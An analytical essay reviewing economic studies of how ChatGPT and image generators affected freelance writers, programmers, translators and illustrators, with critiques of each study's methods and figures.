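Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected about 1.4 million posts from one large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They used the skill tags on each post to sort jobs into clusters, then compared "automation-prone" work (writing, software and web development, engineering) with "manual-intensive" work (data entry, audio and video services). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, automation-prone posts had fallen 21 percent relative to manual ones. Writing fell 30 percent, software 21 percent and engineering 10 percent. For graphic design and 3D modeling, they measured from July 2022, when the image generators began to open to the public, and found a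 fall of 17 percent. They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it. The version later published in *Management Science* keeps the 21 percent figure.

Readers can reproduce the estimate from their published averages. In the average country, weekly writing posts fell by roughly 39 percent after ChatGPT, data entry by 21 percent, and audio and video work by about 7 percent each. The three comparison clusters together fell by about 12 percent, so writing fell by 30 percent relative to them (0.61 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.70).

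But data entry is an odd task to classify as manual, since it consists largely of typing and reformatting text, which language models do well. Writing fell by about 22 percent relative to data entry alone, and by about 34 percent relative to audio and video work alone. The choice of statistical method matters about as much, since the four that Demirci and colleagues tried put the fall in writing between 21 and 32 percent. The fall is therefore better summarized as between a fifth and a third than as 30 percent.

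Search data, as well as timing, support the case that AI caused the fall. Demirci and colleagues measured how often people searched Google for "ChatGPT" together with each type of work. Types with more searches lost more job posts, about 8 percent for a typical increase in searches. A general slump in freelancing would not produce that pattern, though one concentrated in writing and coding might.

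Teutloff and colleagues used finer categories, grouping more than 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 skill clusters. Using GPT-4o and their own judgment, they labeled 12 clusters substitutable, 59 complementary and 45 unaffected. Substitutable meant that a non-expert with a language model could do the work about as well. Posts in the substitutable clusters fell 24 percent relative to the unaffected ones. Most of the writing and translation clusters fell by 20 to 50 percent, and writing "About Us" pages fell 59 percent. Demand for AI chatbot developers nearly tripled. The losses were concentrated in jobs of three weeks or less, where substitutable posts fell by about a quarter. For longer jobs, the fall was not distinguishable from zero.

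In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou tracked individual freelancers rather than job posts. They downloaded the work histories of roughly 80,000 Upwork freelancers and compared writers, proofreaders and copy editors with freelancers in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. Writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Freelancers with strong records fared no better than others and perhaps worse.

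Bids fell much further than any of these measures. Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change*, studied 312,143 freelancers and found that established ones submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids after ChatGPT, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. The fall in bids doesn't mean that demand halved, because people drift away from any website, and a group that researchers fix in late 2022 can lose members but not gain them. Newcomers made up some of the difference, particularly in software and data work, where more people bid. Copywriters and translators, whose fields shrank, were more likely to start bidding for different kinds of work.

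### Hiring up to March 2026

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) extended the record by almost three years in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026, kept the 49,610 freelancers who had opened at least one contract in 2022, and traced their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 onwards.

They gave each freelancer the AI exposure score of her line of work, rather than sorting work into affected and unaffected. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. They then tested whether contracts fell further where the score was higher. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by 7.0 percent relative to a category with no exposure. Over the last four quarters, from April 2025 to March 2026, the gap was 9.6 percent. This is the most recent evidence among these studies, and it shows the gap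 still widening three years after the release.

They mainly wanted to know what clients look at when hiring. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict a freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: her self-description, credentials, reputation on the site and hourly rate. They fitted the model on all 16 combinations of the four and credited each kind of information with its average contribution to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent after ChatGPT's release, while the contribution of the hourly rate rose by 1.1 percent.

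Part of this follows from the arithmetic. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so at least one must fall when demand does. Price could have fallen too, but it rose. Siddiq and Zhang also ran a simpler test comparing the more expensive half of freelancers with the cheaper half. In the last four quarters, the expensive half's lead in contracts narrowed by 7.9 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work. Over the whole period after ChatGPT, the extra narrowing was 3.2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. They interpret the shift as commoditization, in which clients expect AI to even out the quality of freelancers' work and so choose by price. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that it could equally be that clients who cared about credentials left the site and price-conscious ones stayed.

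The price evidence is also limited because Siddiq and Zhang saw each freelancer's hourly rate only as it stood in March 2026, and 61 percent of the contracts were for a fixed price. A designer who halved her fee for a logo but kept the same hourly rate would appear not to have changed her price.

So Hasan's first check, the price of the same task over time, has not been done. The closest substitute is the budget clients announce. Teutloff and colleagues found no clear change in budgets for substitutable work. Demirci and colleagues found that clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT raised their maximum budgets for automation-prone work by 5.7 percent, perhaps because they gave the cheapest jobs to a chatbot and posted the rest. Neither result fits well with logos priced at one dollar, but clients may not pay the budget they announce, and an average over all design work can hide a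 collapse in prices for the cheapest jobs.

His second check, the share of jobs going to new accounts, is also unresolved, because Siddiq and Zhang's sample excludes everyone who joined after 2022. But Teutloff and colleagues recorded the experience level clients asked for. In writing and translation, posts for beginners fell no faster than posts for experienced freelancers. In the complementary fields, which include much programming, posts for beginners fell by about 15 percent while other posts barely changed. The freelancers who told Hasan that AI replaces mainly beginners may therefore be right about software but not about writing and translation.

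### Why the estimates range from 2 to 30 percent

| Study | Data end | What it counts | Change relative to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | July 2023 | Posts | Writing down 30 percent, image work down 17 percent |
| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Posts | Substitutable skills down 24 percent |
| Hui and colleagues | April 2023 | Each freelancer's jobs and earnings | Jobs down 2 percent, earnings down 5 percent |
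| Siddiq and Zhang | March 2026 | Each freelancer's contracts | Down 7 percent, and 9.6 percent in the last year |

These studies' results differ less than they appear to. In most months, most freelancers start no job, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not near zero. A drop of 0.02 on that scale is therefore not a 2 percent fall in jobs. Their result for the share of writers who started any job in a given month is easier to interpret. That share fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10 percent of its earlier level.

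The 7 percent estimate has the same problem. Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts a freelancer had in a quarter, and in 52 percent of cases that number was zero. Freelancers with no contracts cannot lose any, and one who goes from a single contract to none loses all her work, but her figure drops by only 0.69. If each contract in the most exposed work had the same chance of disappearing, and freelancers there were idle as often as everyone else, between 14 and 22 percent of contracts would have to disappear to lower the average by the 0.0725 that Siddiq and Zhang measured. The lower figure applies if active freelancers each held many contracts, and the higher one if each held just one. This range is much closer to the results of the studies of posts.

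Some of the remaining gap is real, because many posts don't lead to a hire. Demirci and colleagues note that as few as 25 percent did. If the clients who switched to ChatGPT were mostly those who used to post without hiring anyone, posts could fall by a fifth with little loss of paid work.

Both studies of freelancers also miss the people who closed their accounts. For example, 100 copywriters might have one contract each in 2022. By 2026, 30 of them have closed their accounts and the other 70 have 60 contracts between them. A researcher who downloads the 70 remaining profiles sees contracts fall from 70 to 60, or 14 percent, when the true fall is 40 percent. Newcomers cause the opposite error, because if people who joined in 2024 took some of the older freelancers' contracts, the older freelancers' losses would exaggerate the fall in demand. Nobody outside the platforms can tell which error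 is larger.

A relative fall can be much larger than an actual one. Teutloff and colleagues report that substitutable posts fell 24 percent relative to unaffected clusters, but much of that gap arose because the unaffected clusters grew by 17 percent after ChatGPT's release. They subtract 17 from 24 to put the actual fall at 7 percent. The changes have to be multiplied, though, and 1.17 × 0.76 ≈ 0.89, so the actual fall was about 11 percent. The 11 percent figure shows a writer how much less work there is than before, while the 24 percent figure is a better estimate of ChatGPT's effect, provided that writing would otherwise have grown with the rest of the platform.

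### Raw counts and client spending

News articles more often quote raw counts, which have no comparison group. The data company Bloomberry counted Upwork posts from late 2022 to February 2024 and reported that writing jobs fell 33 percent while graphic design jobs rose 8 percent. The writing figure is close to that of Demirci and colleagues, but their estimate for design is negative. Both design figures can be right, on different platforms and dates, if design grew more slowly than other work, which a raw count does not measure.

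Raw counts of job posts are most misleading when a whole platform is shrinking. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the average country fell in every cluster that Demirci and colleagues tracked, including audio work. Attributing each cluster's decline to AI would imply that ChatGPT was replacing sound engineers in early 2023.

Spending data suggest a broad contraction since then. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which sells expense-management software. Among firms that were using online freelance marketplaces in early 2022, the marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of these firms spent nothing on the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2025.

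Stevens's figures are good evidence that the firms that had relied most on freelancers left the marketplaces, but poor evidence of why. He estimates that these firms added only three cents of AI spending for each dollar they withdrew, and he describes this as a large cost saving. It is a saving only if AI now does all the work that dollar used to buy. The firms may instead have hired employees, switched to an agency or finished their projects. Stevens also selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway. The heaviest users had spent even more in late 2021, which suggests their spending was already falling before ChatGPT's launch, which he misdates to October 2022.

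### How far platforms stand for the wider market

Unlike any single platform's records, Ramp's cover seven marketplaces, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, so a client who moves from one to another does not count as lost. A client who leaves Upwork for another marketplace disappears from Upwork's own data, as does one who starts paying a writer directly to avoid the platform's fees. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers work on several platforms at once, but they could not see work outside Upwork.

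The studies have barely examined whether fees, rather than AI, could explain the losses. Teutloff and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from changes in pricing or marketing, and note only that traffic to the site stayed about constant. A new charge on every contract would cancel out of the comparison if it discouraged all clients equally, but a fee on writing jobs alone would not. A charge on every contract might also discourage small jobs most, which is where they found the losses, but short jobs in the unaffected clusters grew over the same months.

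Some freelancers arrange fake jobs on these sites to build up a work history. Hui and colleagues tried to remove these jobs by dropping anyone whose first job paid less than 5 percent or more than 500 percent of the average for their first five jobs. That rule removed roughly a fifth of freelancers, presumably including many honest ones whose first job was small.

AI also makes posts and bids less reliable as evidence. Wiles and Horton, cited by Siddiq and Zhang, found that posts drafted by AI are more generic and contain less information about the job. Upwork, Fiverr and PeoplePerHour have all added AI tools, and Upwork's assistant helps freelancers write proposals, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Posts and bids will multiply when they take seconds to write, so a 2026 count overstates interest compared with a 2021 count. Contracts and payments are harder to inflate, so they are the better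 series for recent years.

Even complete data from these sites would cover an unusual kind of work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple task as one that has a clear goal and needs little specialist knowledge, context or coordination with other tasks. Platform jobs tend to be simple in this sense because a stranger has to be able to do them from a short description. A novelist's translator, or an illustrator who has worked with the same art director for ten years, seldom finds work through a bidding site. Platform data therefore probably show these workers' losses late or not at all, and overstate how fast the average client in these trades has switched to AI.

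Platforms also publish research about themselves. The slides on which Yiu and colleagues presented their study in October 2024 carry Upwork's copyright notice. Upwork benefits from the message that freelancers are adapting, which is roughly what Yiu and colleagues stress, while researchers who collected public data from Upwork on their own stress losses. Yiu and colleagues' findings may still be right, since only the platform can supply complete records of bids, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis. A monthly release of posts, contracts, payments and closed accounts by category, with the dates of every fee change, would settle many of these disputes, and the platforms already hold all of this data.

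## What has happened to translators?

Translation is a good place to test early labor signals because translators were complaining about automation well before ChatGPT, and researchers can now compare some of those complaints with later figures. Demirci and colleagues left translation out because software had already changed it. Google launched its free online translator in 2006 and a phone app in 2010, and neural networks greatly improved machine translation from about 2016.

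### How the work and the pay changed

Many freelance translators get their work from agencies, which pay by the word, or by the minute of video for subtitles. As agencies move from translation to post-editing, they cut those rates.

In mid-2023 Arle Lommel, an analyst at the research firm CSA, estimated that a post-edited translation cost the client about 60 percent as much as a fully human one, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*. Mark Hemming, a British translator interviewed for the same article, thought that rates had barely moved in 10 or 12 years and that well-paid work had become harder to find. If prices rise 3 percent a year, a rate that stays the same buys 30 percent less after 12 years. One reader replied that agencies were also cutting rates by 30 to 40 percent because their customers now expected a discount of that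 size.

In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), translators described deeper cuts. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said a large agency cut his rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay, and working twice as fast would still leave it 40 percent lower. Another translator said agencies had cut the rate per word for legal, financial and academic texts by about half.

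Agencies assume that correcting a draft is much faster than translating. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, disagrees, because a careful editor has to read the Chinese original and the English draft together. He said this was two or three times harder than translating and paid half as much. Nobody has timed these translators, so their hourly loss is unknown. The newsletter gives no dates for the two cuts, and either could have happened before 2023.

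Translators dislike post-editing more because of the working conditions than because of the software, according to *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025). Agencies and translation platforms impose the work without negotiation, pay poorly for it and break texts into fragments, so translators rarely see the whole document.

Post-editing also depends on clients wanting a person to check the text, and many don't. Lommel pointed out that the alternative to a rough translation is usually no translation. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's version. Clients keep paying people where a mistake would be expensive. Barbara Leon, a legal translator in Spain, told Understanding AI that ChatGPT would translate the legal term "trust" as *confianza*, the Spanish word for confidence in someone, though the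 term has 20 or 30 possible legal equivalents. Some courts and agencies also require a qualified person to sign the translation.

Official statistics count post-editors, who correct machine translations, as translators, so the number of jobs does not change when translators move to post-editing. If clients later drop the human check, those jobs disappear some years after translators first complained about their rates.

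### The 28,000 jobs that never appeared

The largest study of machine translation and jobs mostly covers the years before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of the University of Oxford, compared the number of translators and interpreters with interest in Google Translate, measured from Google searches, across 695 local labor markets in the United States after 2010. Employment grew more slowly where interest grew faster. Each extra percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 points less growth in translators' employment, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research.

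Frey uses this relationship in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* to estimate that the country created about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have. These are not dismissals. The occupation grew by 19,900 over that period, from 58,400 translators and interpreters to 78,300, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With another 28,000 jobs it would have reached 106,300, growing by 4.7 percent a year instead of 2.3 percent. That rate is high but believable, since the bureau's count grew by about 4.1 percent a year between 2008 and 2018.

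Simply comparing Google Translate use and interpreting jobs across cities could be misleading. If a city dismissed its court interpreters to save money and residents started using Google Translate on their phones instead, the budget cut would have caused both the fall in jobs and the rise in Google Translate use.

Llanos-Paredes and Frey dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the tool but has no other connection to translators' jobs. Here is an invented example. A phone company installs the app on its handsets, and for reasons unrelated to language the company is popular in some cities and not in others. Use of the app is 10 points higher in the first group, and translators' employment grows 7 points less there. Each point of use then costs

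7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 points of growth.

The budget cut no longer distorts the result, because it is unrelated to which phone company people chose. The method fails if the instrument affects translators in some other way, for example because the phone company was popular mainly in cities where exporters were already closing. Researchers can argue that no such connection exists, but they can't prove it from the data.

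Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where the tool should have no effect. If Google Translate use had appeared to reduce the number of plumbers, for instance, the method would have been picking up some general difference between cities.

These checks make it likely that machine translation slowed hiring. The national total of 28,000 is less certain, because the study measures differences between places. If Google Translate reduced demand by the same amount everywhere, the comparison would miss the loss. If a publisher in New York used the software instead of a translator in Ohio, the loss would appear in Ohio and the software use in New York. Calculating the national total also requires assuming that places with no increase in use had no losses. The true figure could be well above or below 28,000.

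The translation-software company wxrks, which has an interest in the answer, has objected to the study. Gomes, in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, relays three arguments from its founder. The first is that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while the companies that buy most translation use contracts and suppliers. This is a fair criticism of using searches to measure business use, but if the measure is merely noisy, the estimated effect would normally be too small. The second is that agencies have networks of freelancers and seldom advertise. This matters for the study's findings on job advertisements, but not for its employment figures, which come from a household survey. The third, that the work may have moved to cheaper countries, is harder to dismiss.

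The study also found that employers in places with heavy use of machine translation advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, with smaller falls in IT and engineering. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that translators' wages dipped after the app's launch and then recovered. This recovery gives little support to complaints about pay, but wage statistics cover employees, and most of the complaints come from freelancers.

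### What ChatGPT added

*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* measured demand for translation work on one large freelance platform after Google introduced neural translation in 2016 and again after ChatGPT's release. It separated regular translation from transcreation, in which the translator adapts an advertisement or slogan to another culture. Google's system reduced demand for regular translation (by 13 to 20 percent, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues) but had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT caused larger drops in demand for both.

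Translators who had concluded from the earlier episode that creative work was safe were therefore relying on outdated evidence. In mid-2023 Marc Eybert-Guillon, whose firm translates video games, told Understanding AI that translators had been "in danger" from AI for ten years and nothing had happened.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, give the most detailed estimates for translators after ChatGPT. They used work histories from a large freelance platform to compare translators and web developers with construction designers, whose work they judged ChatGPT would barely affect. They matched people with similar experience, pay and ratings, and measured changes between May to October 2022 and January to October 2023. Relative to the construction designers, translators' jobs fell 9 percent and their earnings 30 percent, while web developers' jobs rose 6 percent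 and their earnings 66 percent. The loss of translation jobs grew from about 7 percent in January 2023 to about 12 percent in October.

Months without work distort the 30 percent estimate, as they distort Hui and colleagues' estimate, because translators in the full sample had a translation job in only about 19 of every 100 months. The figure therefore does not mean that translators charged 30 percent less. If they had earned the same in the months they worked, the result would mean roughly six fewer working months in every 100. That is still a loss of about a quarter, which is larger than the 9 percent fall in jobs suggests.

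The comparison group is also a problem. The same method shows photographers' earnings rising by 177 percent relative to construction designers, and ChatGPT is very unlikely to have caused that. More likely, construction designers had a bad 2023, which would make everyone else look better. If so, translators lost more than Qiao and colleagues estimate, and web developers gained less. A smaller gain for web developers would also fit better with the fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues found.

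To explain why one tool could help web developers and hurt translators, Qiao and colleagues built a model of n workers competing to sell the same service. A worker's cost for one job is c without AI and (1 − a)c with it, where a is the share of the tasks AI can do. The price clients will pay falls as workers offer more, at a rate b, from a ceiling S. Each worker then sells

q = (S − (1 − a)c) ÷ (b(n + 1)).

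Better AI lowers a translator's costs, which increases the work each translator gets. It also lowers the most that clients will pay, because more of them do the job themselves. Suppose a job costs a translator $100 of effort, and better software saves $10 by taking over another tenth of it. Each translator then gets more work if the most that clients will pay falls by less than $10, and less work if it falls by more. Qiao and colleagues call the point where these effects balance the inflection point, and they argue that ChatGPT's first version had already passed it for translation.

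The model fits what happened in both trades but, as the paper acknowledges, gives no way to find the inflection point in advance. It also assumes a fixed number of workers. Software that makes translation easier lets more people offer it, which divides the work among more translators and would bring losses sooner.

Experienced translators, those with an above-median number of past jobs on the platform, lost about 14 percent of their jobs, while the rest lost 4 percent. Part of the gap may arise because people with few jobs have few to lose. But it is consistent with what translators told the Financial Times, that experienced people are refusing post-editing and leaving while less skilled people take it on. In software, by contrast, experienced developers seem to be gaining most.

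### Rising demand, interpreters and offshoring

This does not mean that people are buying less translation. Understanding AI cites a CSA estimate that worldwide revenue from language services grew 23 percent after inflation between 2012 and 2022, and Lommel said clients were using the discount on post-edited work to have more text translated. Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, described the same effect in a June 2024 piece by NPR's *Planet Money*, which Michigan Public republished as *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*.

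Frey gives the American translation industry's revenue as $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, a rise of 10 percent. American consumer prices rose about 18 percent over those years. Unless Frey's figures are already adjusted for inflation, the industry shrank in real terms while the number of words it translated presumably grew.

Growing demand protects translators only if it outpaces the fall in paid human work per document. If the price falls to 60 percent of its old level, clients have to buy 67 percent more text to spend the same amount, and some of that money now goes to software companies. Some of the new work goes to people whom statistics don't count as translators. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes technology jobs in the language industry as fairly healthy.

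The official count combines interpreters and translators, so interpreting jobs may be masking a loss among translators. At least 29 percent of the combined jobs in 2023 were in schools, hospitals and government, according to Slator. Civil rights law requires many public bodies to provide language services, whatever machine translation costs. Qiao and colleagues separately studied freelancers in a platform category that combines interpreting with language tutoring. These freelancers took on about 7 percent fewer jobs relative to construction designers, but the change in their earnings was too small to distinguish from zero.

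Qiao and colleagues found no difference between the losses of American translators and those of others, though with a margin of about 10 percent either way. Cheaper foreign competition is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall on that platform, since it should have hurt American translators more. It may matter more at agencies, especially if post-editing lets them replace an expensive expert with a cheaper editor abroad. AI and offshoring would then be parts of the same decision, and the job loss could not be clearly attributed to either one.

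The role of budget cuts is harder to test. In early 2024, news outlets reported that Duolingo had replaced translators with AI. Its CEO, Luis von Ahn, told *Planet Money* that the company had cut about 10 percent of its contractors, none of them full-time employees, and that AI was only part of the reason. Von Ahn has a motive to play the cuts down and news outlets have one to dramatize them, so an outsider cannot tell how many contracts were lost to AI and how many to ordinary cost-cutting.

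### Were the translators early?

Translators complained in 2023. In 2024, reporters asked why so many translation jobs remained, but in 2026 the official figures seemed to support the translators' complaints.

| Date | Source | Finding | Period of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Understanding AI | Translators report frozen rates and scarcer work; jobs up 19 percent, real median pay down 8 percent | 2010 to 2021 |
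| June 2024 | Michigan Public | Jobs up 49.4 percent, later up 11 percent | 2008 to 2018, then 2020 to 2023 |
| 2026 | Financial Times | Translators' share of US employment almost 20 percent below its peak | Growth slowed around 2010; marked fall in the last five years |

The last column shows that each report covered years well before its own date, which suggests that translators' complaints did not run three years ahead of the statistics.

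The June 2024 report was poor evidence against the complaints. Its larger figure stops in 2018, before most of the price cuts that translators describe, and *Planet Money* warned that a change in the bureau's method made later figures less reliable. The 11 percent growth between 2020 and 2023 is within the margin of error for such a small occupation, and it is measured from a pandemic year when many schools and courts had closed. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, interviewed for the piece, expected translators to keep their jobs but earn less, which matches the complaints better than the job count does.

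In an April 2023 press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement*, Lightcast announced that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals. But the underlying study, the OECD's *Not lost in translation*, used only postings from 2015 to 2019.

The Financial Times figure is stronger, but it is still weak evidence that ChatGPT took staff jobs. The newspaper says its data cover only employees, which suggests they come from the OEWS. That survey's count of translators and interpreters barely changed between May 2023 and May 2025. If the newspaper did use it, nearly all of the fall had happened by the May 2023 estimate, and five of the six panels behind that estimate predate ChatGPT. Neural translation or the pandemic, which stopped much in-person interpreting, could explain an earlier fall. The bureau's wider count, which includes the self-employed,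 rose from 69,400 in 2021 to 73,900 in 2025.

The complaints about pay came late. The Financial Times found that translators' pay peaked relative to the average around 2010, when growth in their numbers also slowed, so Hemming was describing more than a decade of stagnation when he spoke in 2023. The newspaper also reports that translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time. *Planet Money*, however, reported that translators earned $57,090 a year in 2023, compared with about $48,000 for the typical worker. The two reports may be using different measures, since high earners pull the average above what the typical worker earns.

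Translators' complaints look most useful for freelance work. The Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times, shows that new translation projects on the major marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This count isn't adjusted for the general decline in business on those marketplaces, so ChatGPT caused only part of the fall. But Qiao and colleagues found a loss beginning in January 2023 even relative to a comparison group. Translators who said in mid-2023 that work was scarcer were therefore describing a decline that had already begun, as were at least some of the 36 percent who told the Society of Authors in January 2024 that they had lost work to AI.

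The 2023 complaints were a fast measure of freelance demand. They have not yet proved to be a leading indicator for staff jobs, because the number of employed translators has stayed level since 2023. But the survey pools three years of data, which would hide most of a recent fall, so staff jobs could have been lost since 2024 without yet showing in the figures.

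## What has happened to illustrators?

Capable image generators became available within a few months in 2022, which makes it easier to compare the illustration trade before and after. Translators, by contrast, had already had free machine translation for 16 years when ChatGPT appeared. Official statistics include little about illustrators, but they show and sell much of their work on websites that keep a record of every picture, so researchers can track what artists post, what buyers choose and what clients offer to pay.

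### Fewer posts and less attention on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where more than 100 million registered users share anime- and manga-style art. On 3 October 2022 the subscription service NovelAI launched an image generator that drew anime characters far better than earlier tools, for as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. The same prompt gave a slightly different picture each time, so the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes consistent between panels.

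Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used that gap for a difference-in-differences estimate in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. By March 2023, illustrators' monthly posts had fallen 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. Posting by the two groups had followed parallel trends before the launch. Fewer than one in 200 of these artists switched to AI. The AI images came mainly from newcomers, who posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators posted one or two.

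Illustrators on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers or clients, so attention matters to them almost as much as sales. Kim and colleagues measured attention by bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures. New bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30 percent relative to comics. Viewers also bookmarked the AI pictures, which averaged 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months online, compared with 75 for human illustrations.

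Competition seems to explain the lost attention. Most Pixiv artists draw characters from a franchise such as Pokémon, and AI images became much more common in some franchises than in others. Human illustrations lost about 11 percent more of their bookmarks for each additional AI picture per ten that people used to post in the franchise. The link with the number of posts was much weaker and could be chance.

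Artists may also post less because they don't want AI companies to train on their work. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied the art site DeviantArt, which added its own generator in November 2022 and let the company train on members' art by default. Afterwards, digital artists who did not use AI published 21 percent fewer works relative to artists who make physical crafts. Hiding work would reduce posts even if no client had replaced an illustrator with AI. But it would not explain why the pictures that illustrators did post on Pixiv got less attention from viewers.

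The 10 percent figure probably understates how much illustrators withdrew. Kim and colleagues follow each artist only from first post to last, so an illustrator who quit in November 2022 drops out of the data instead of being counted as posting nothing. About a fifth of their comic artists also posted many illustrations, which would further narrow the measured gap between illustrators and comic artists.

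It also mostly measures hobbyists. Only 2.3 percent of the illustrators were commercial, meaning that more than half of their posts linked to a site where people could pay them. These commercial illustrators kept up their posting about 6 percent better than hobbyist illustrators did. Kim and colleagues report a larger fall for commercial illustrators (14.3 percent, against 9.4 percent for the others) because they compare each group with comic artists of the same type, and commercial comic artists increased their posting by about 12 percent relative to hobbyist ones.

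The comparison offers comic artists little reassurance because it rests on a technical weakness of 2022 software. By 2026 an AI-created manga, *My Dear Wife, Will You Be My Lover?*, had done well online, according to Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators*. Some translators had also wrongly assumed that creative work was safe from AI.

### A marketplace that let AI images in

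Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and publishers license instead of commissioning their own. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock-image sites, where buyers subscribe for a set number of pictures a month. Every picture costs the same, and the seller gets a third of the price, about $1 on a plan that offers ten images for $30. Sellers can't cut their prices, so they lose sales when competition increases. The site sells photographs as well as illustrations, and the results do not separate them.

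In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labeled them, and began doing so about six months later. It continued to ban AI images of real brands because of copyright. Goldberg and Lam therefore compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. After the site began accepting AI images, the number of new images under the ordinary terms more than doubled relative to the brand names. The number of new images made without AI fell by 20 percent, and the number of people selling them fell by 22 percent. Total sales rose, but sales of images made without AI fell by about 32 percent.

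How much total sales rose is less clear. Goldberg and Lam's introduction gives 39 percent, a figure that Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, repeats for Stanford's business school. But 0.39 is the change in the logarithm of sales, and to turn it into a percentage one has to calculate

e^0.39 ≈ 1.48,

which is a rise of 48 percent. Roughly speaking, for every 100 images that people would have sold without the change, they sold 68, and AI sellers sold another 80. On those figures, about two in five AI sales replaced a human one, and the rest were new business.

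That split depends on a guess about when images sold. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in the month its seller uploaded it. When they spread sales over later months instead, total sales rose by only 13 percent and human sales fell by 34 percent. Under that assumption, AI sellers made about 47 sales for every 34 that human sellers lost, so nearly three in four AI sales replaced a human one. The loss to human sellers is about the same under either assumption, but the market grows less under the second.

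Much of the decline came in the six months between the announcement and the rule change, when new images made without AI fell by 14 percent and their sales by 13 percent. Competition from AI images on the site cannot explain that part of the loss. Some sellers may have left in anticipation or in protest, and some buyers may already have been generating pictures elsewhere. Sellers might also have moved from ordinary subjects to branded ones, where they had no competition from AI, which would make the losses look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they matched the two groups in other ways.

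Legal rules on pictures of people did little to protect human sellers' sales. Anyone who sells a picture of a recognizable person on the site needs that person's written permission, which is harder to arrange for an AI image. In markets that mostly show people, a larger share of sellers kept working, and the number of new images made without AI fell by 17 percent, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. But sales of images made without AI fell by about a third in both groups of markets.

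### Cheaper commissions after a leak

Pixiv posts and stock sales differ from commissions, in which a client pays an illustrator to draw something new. The closest evidence on commissions comes from China and covers only the first months of image generators. On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI launched its generator, hackers stole the model and put it online for anyone to use. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) argue in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* that this leak introduced image generators to Chinese artists and clients, who had little access to foreign services.

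They collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a website where clients post a description and a budget and artists offer to do the work. They compared orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of an anime character, with orders for wallpapers, which they judged the leaked model would draw badly. They found that prices fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent.

Those three numbers can't all be right. If clients paid 36 percent of the old price for 221 percent of the old number of orders, revenue would fall by a fifth. Zhang and colleagues made the same mistake with logarithms as Goldberg and Lam, and the errors here are larger because the changes are larger.

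| Result | Change in the logarithm | Percentage as reported | Correct percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-image sales (Goldberg and Lam) | 0.390 | up 39 | up 48 |
| Commission prices (Zhang and colleagues) | −0.643 | down 64 | down 47 |
| Commission orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.21 | up 121 | up 235 |
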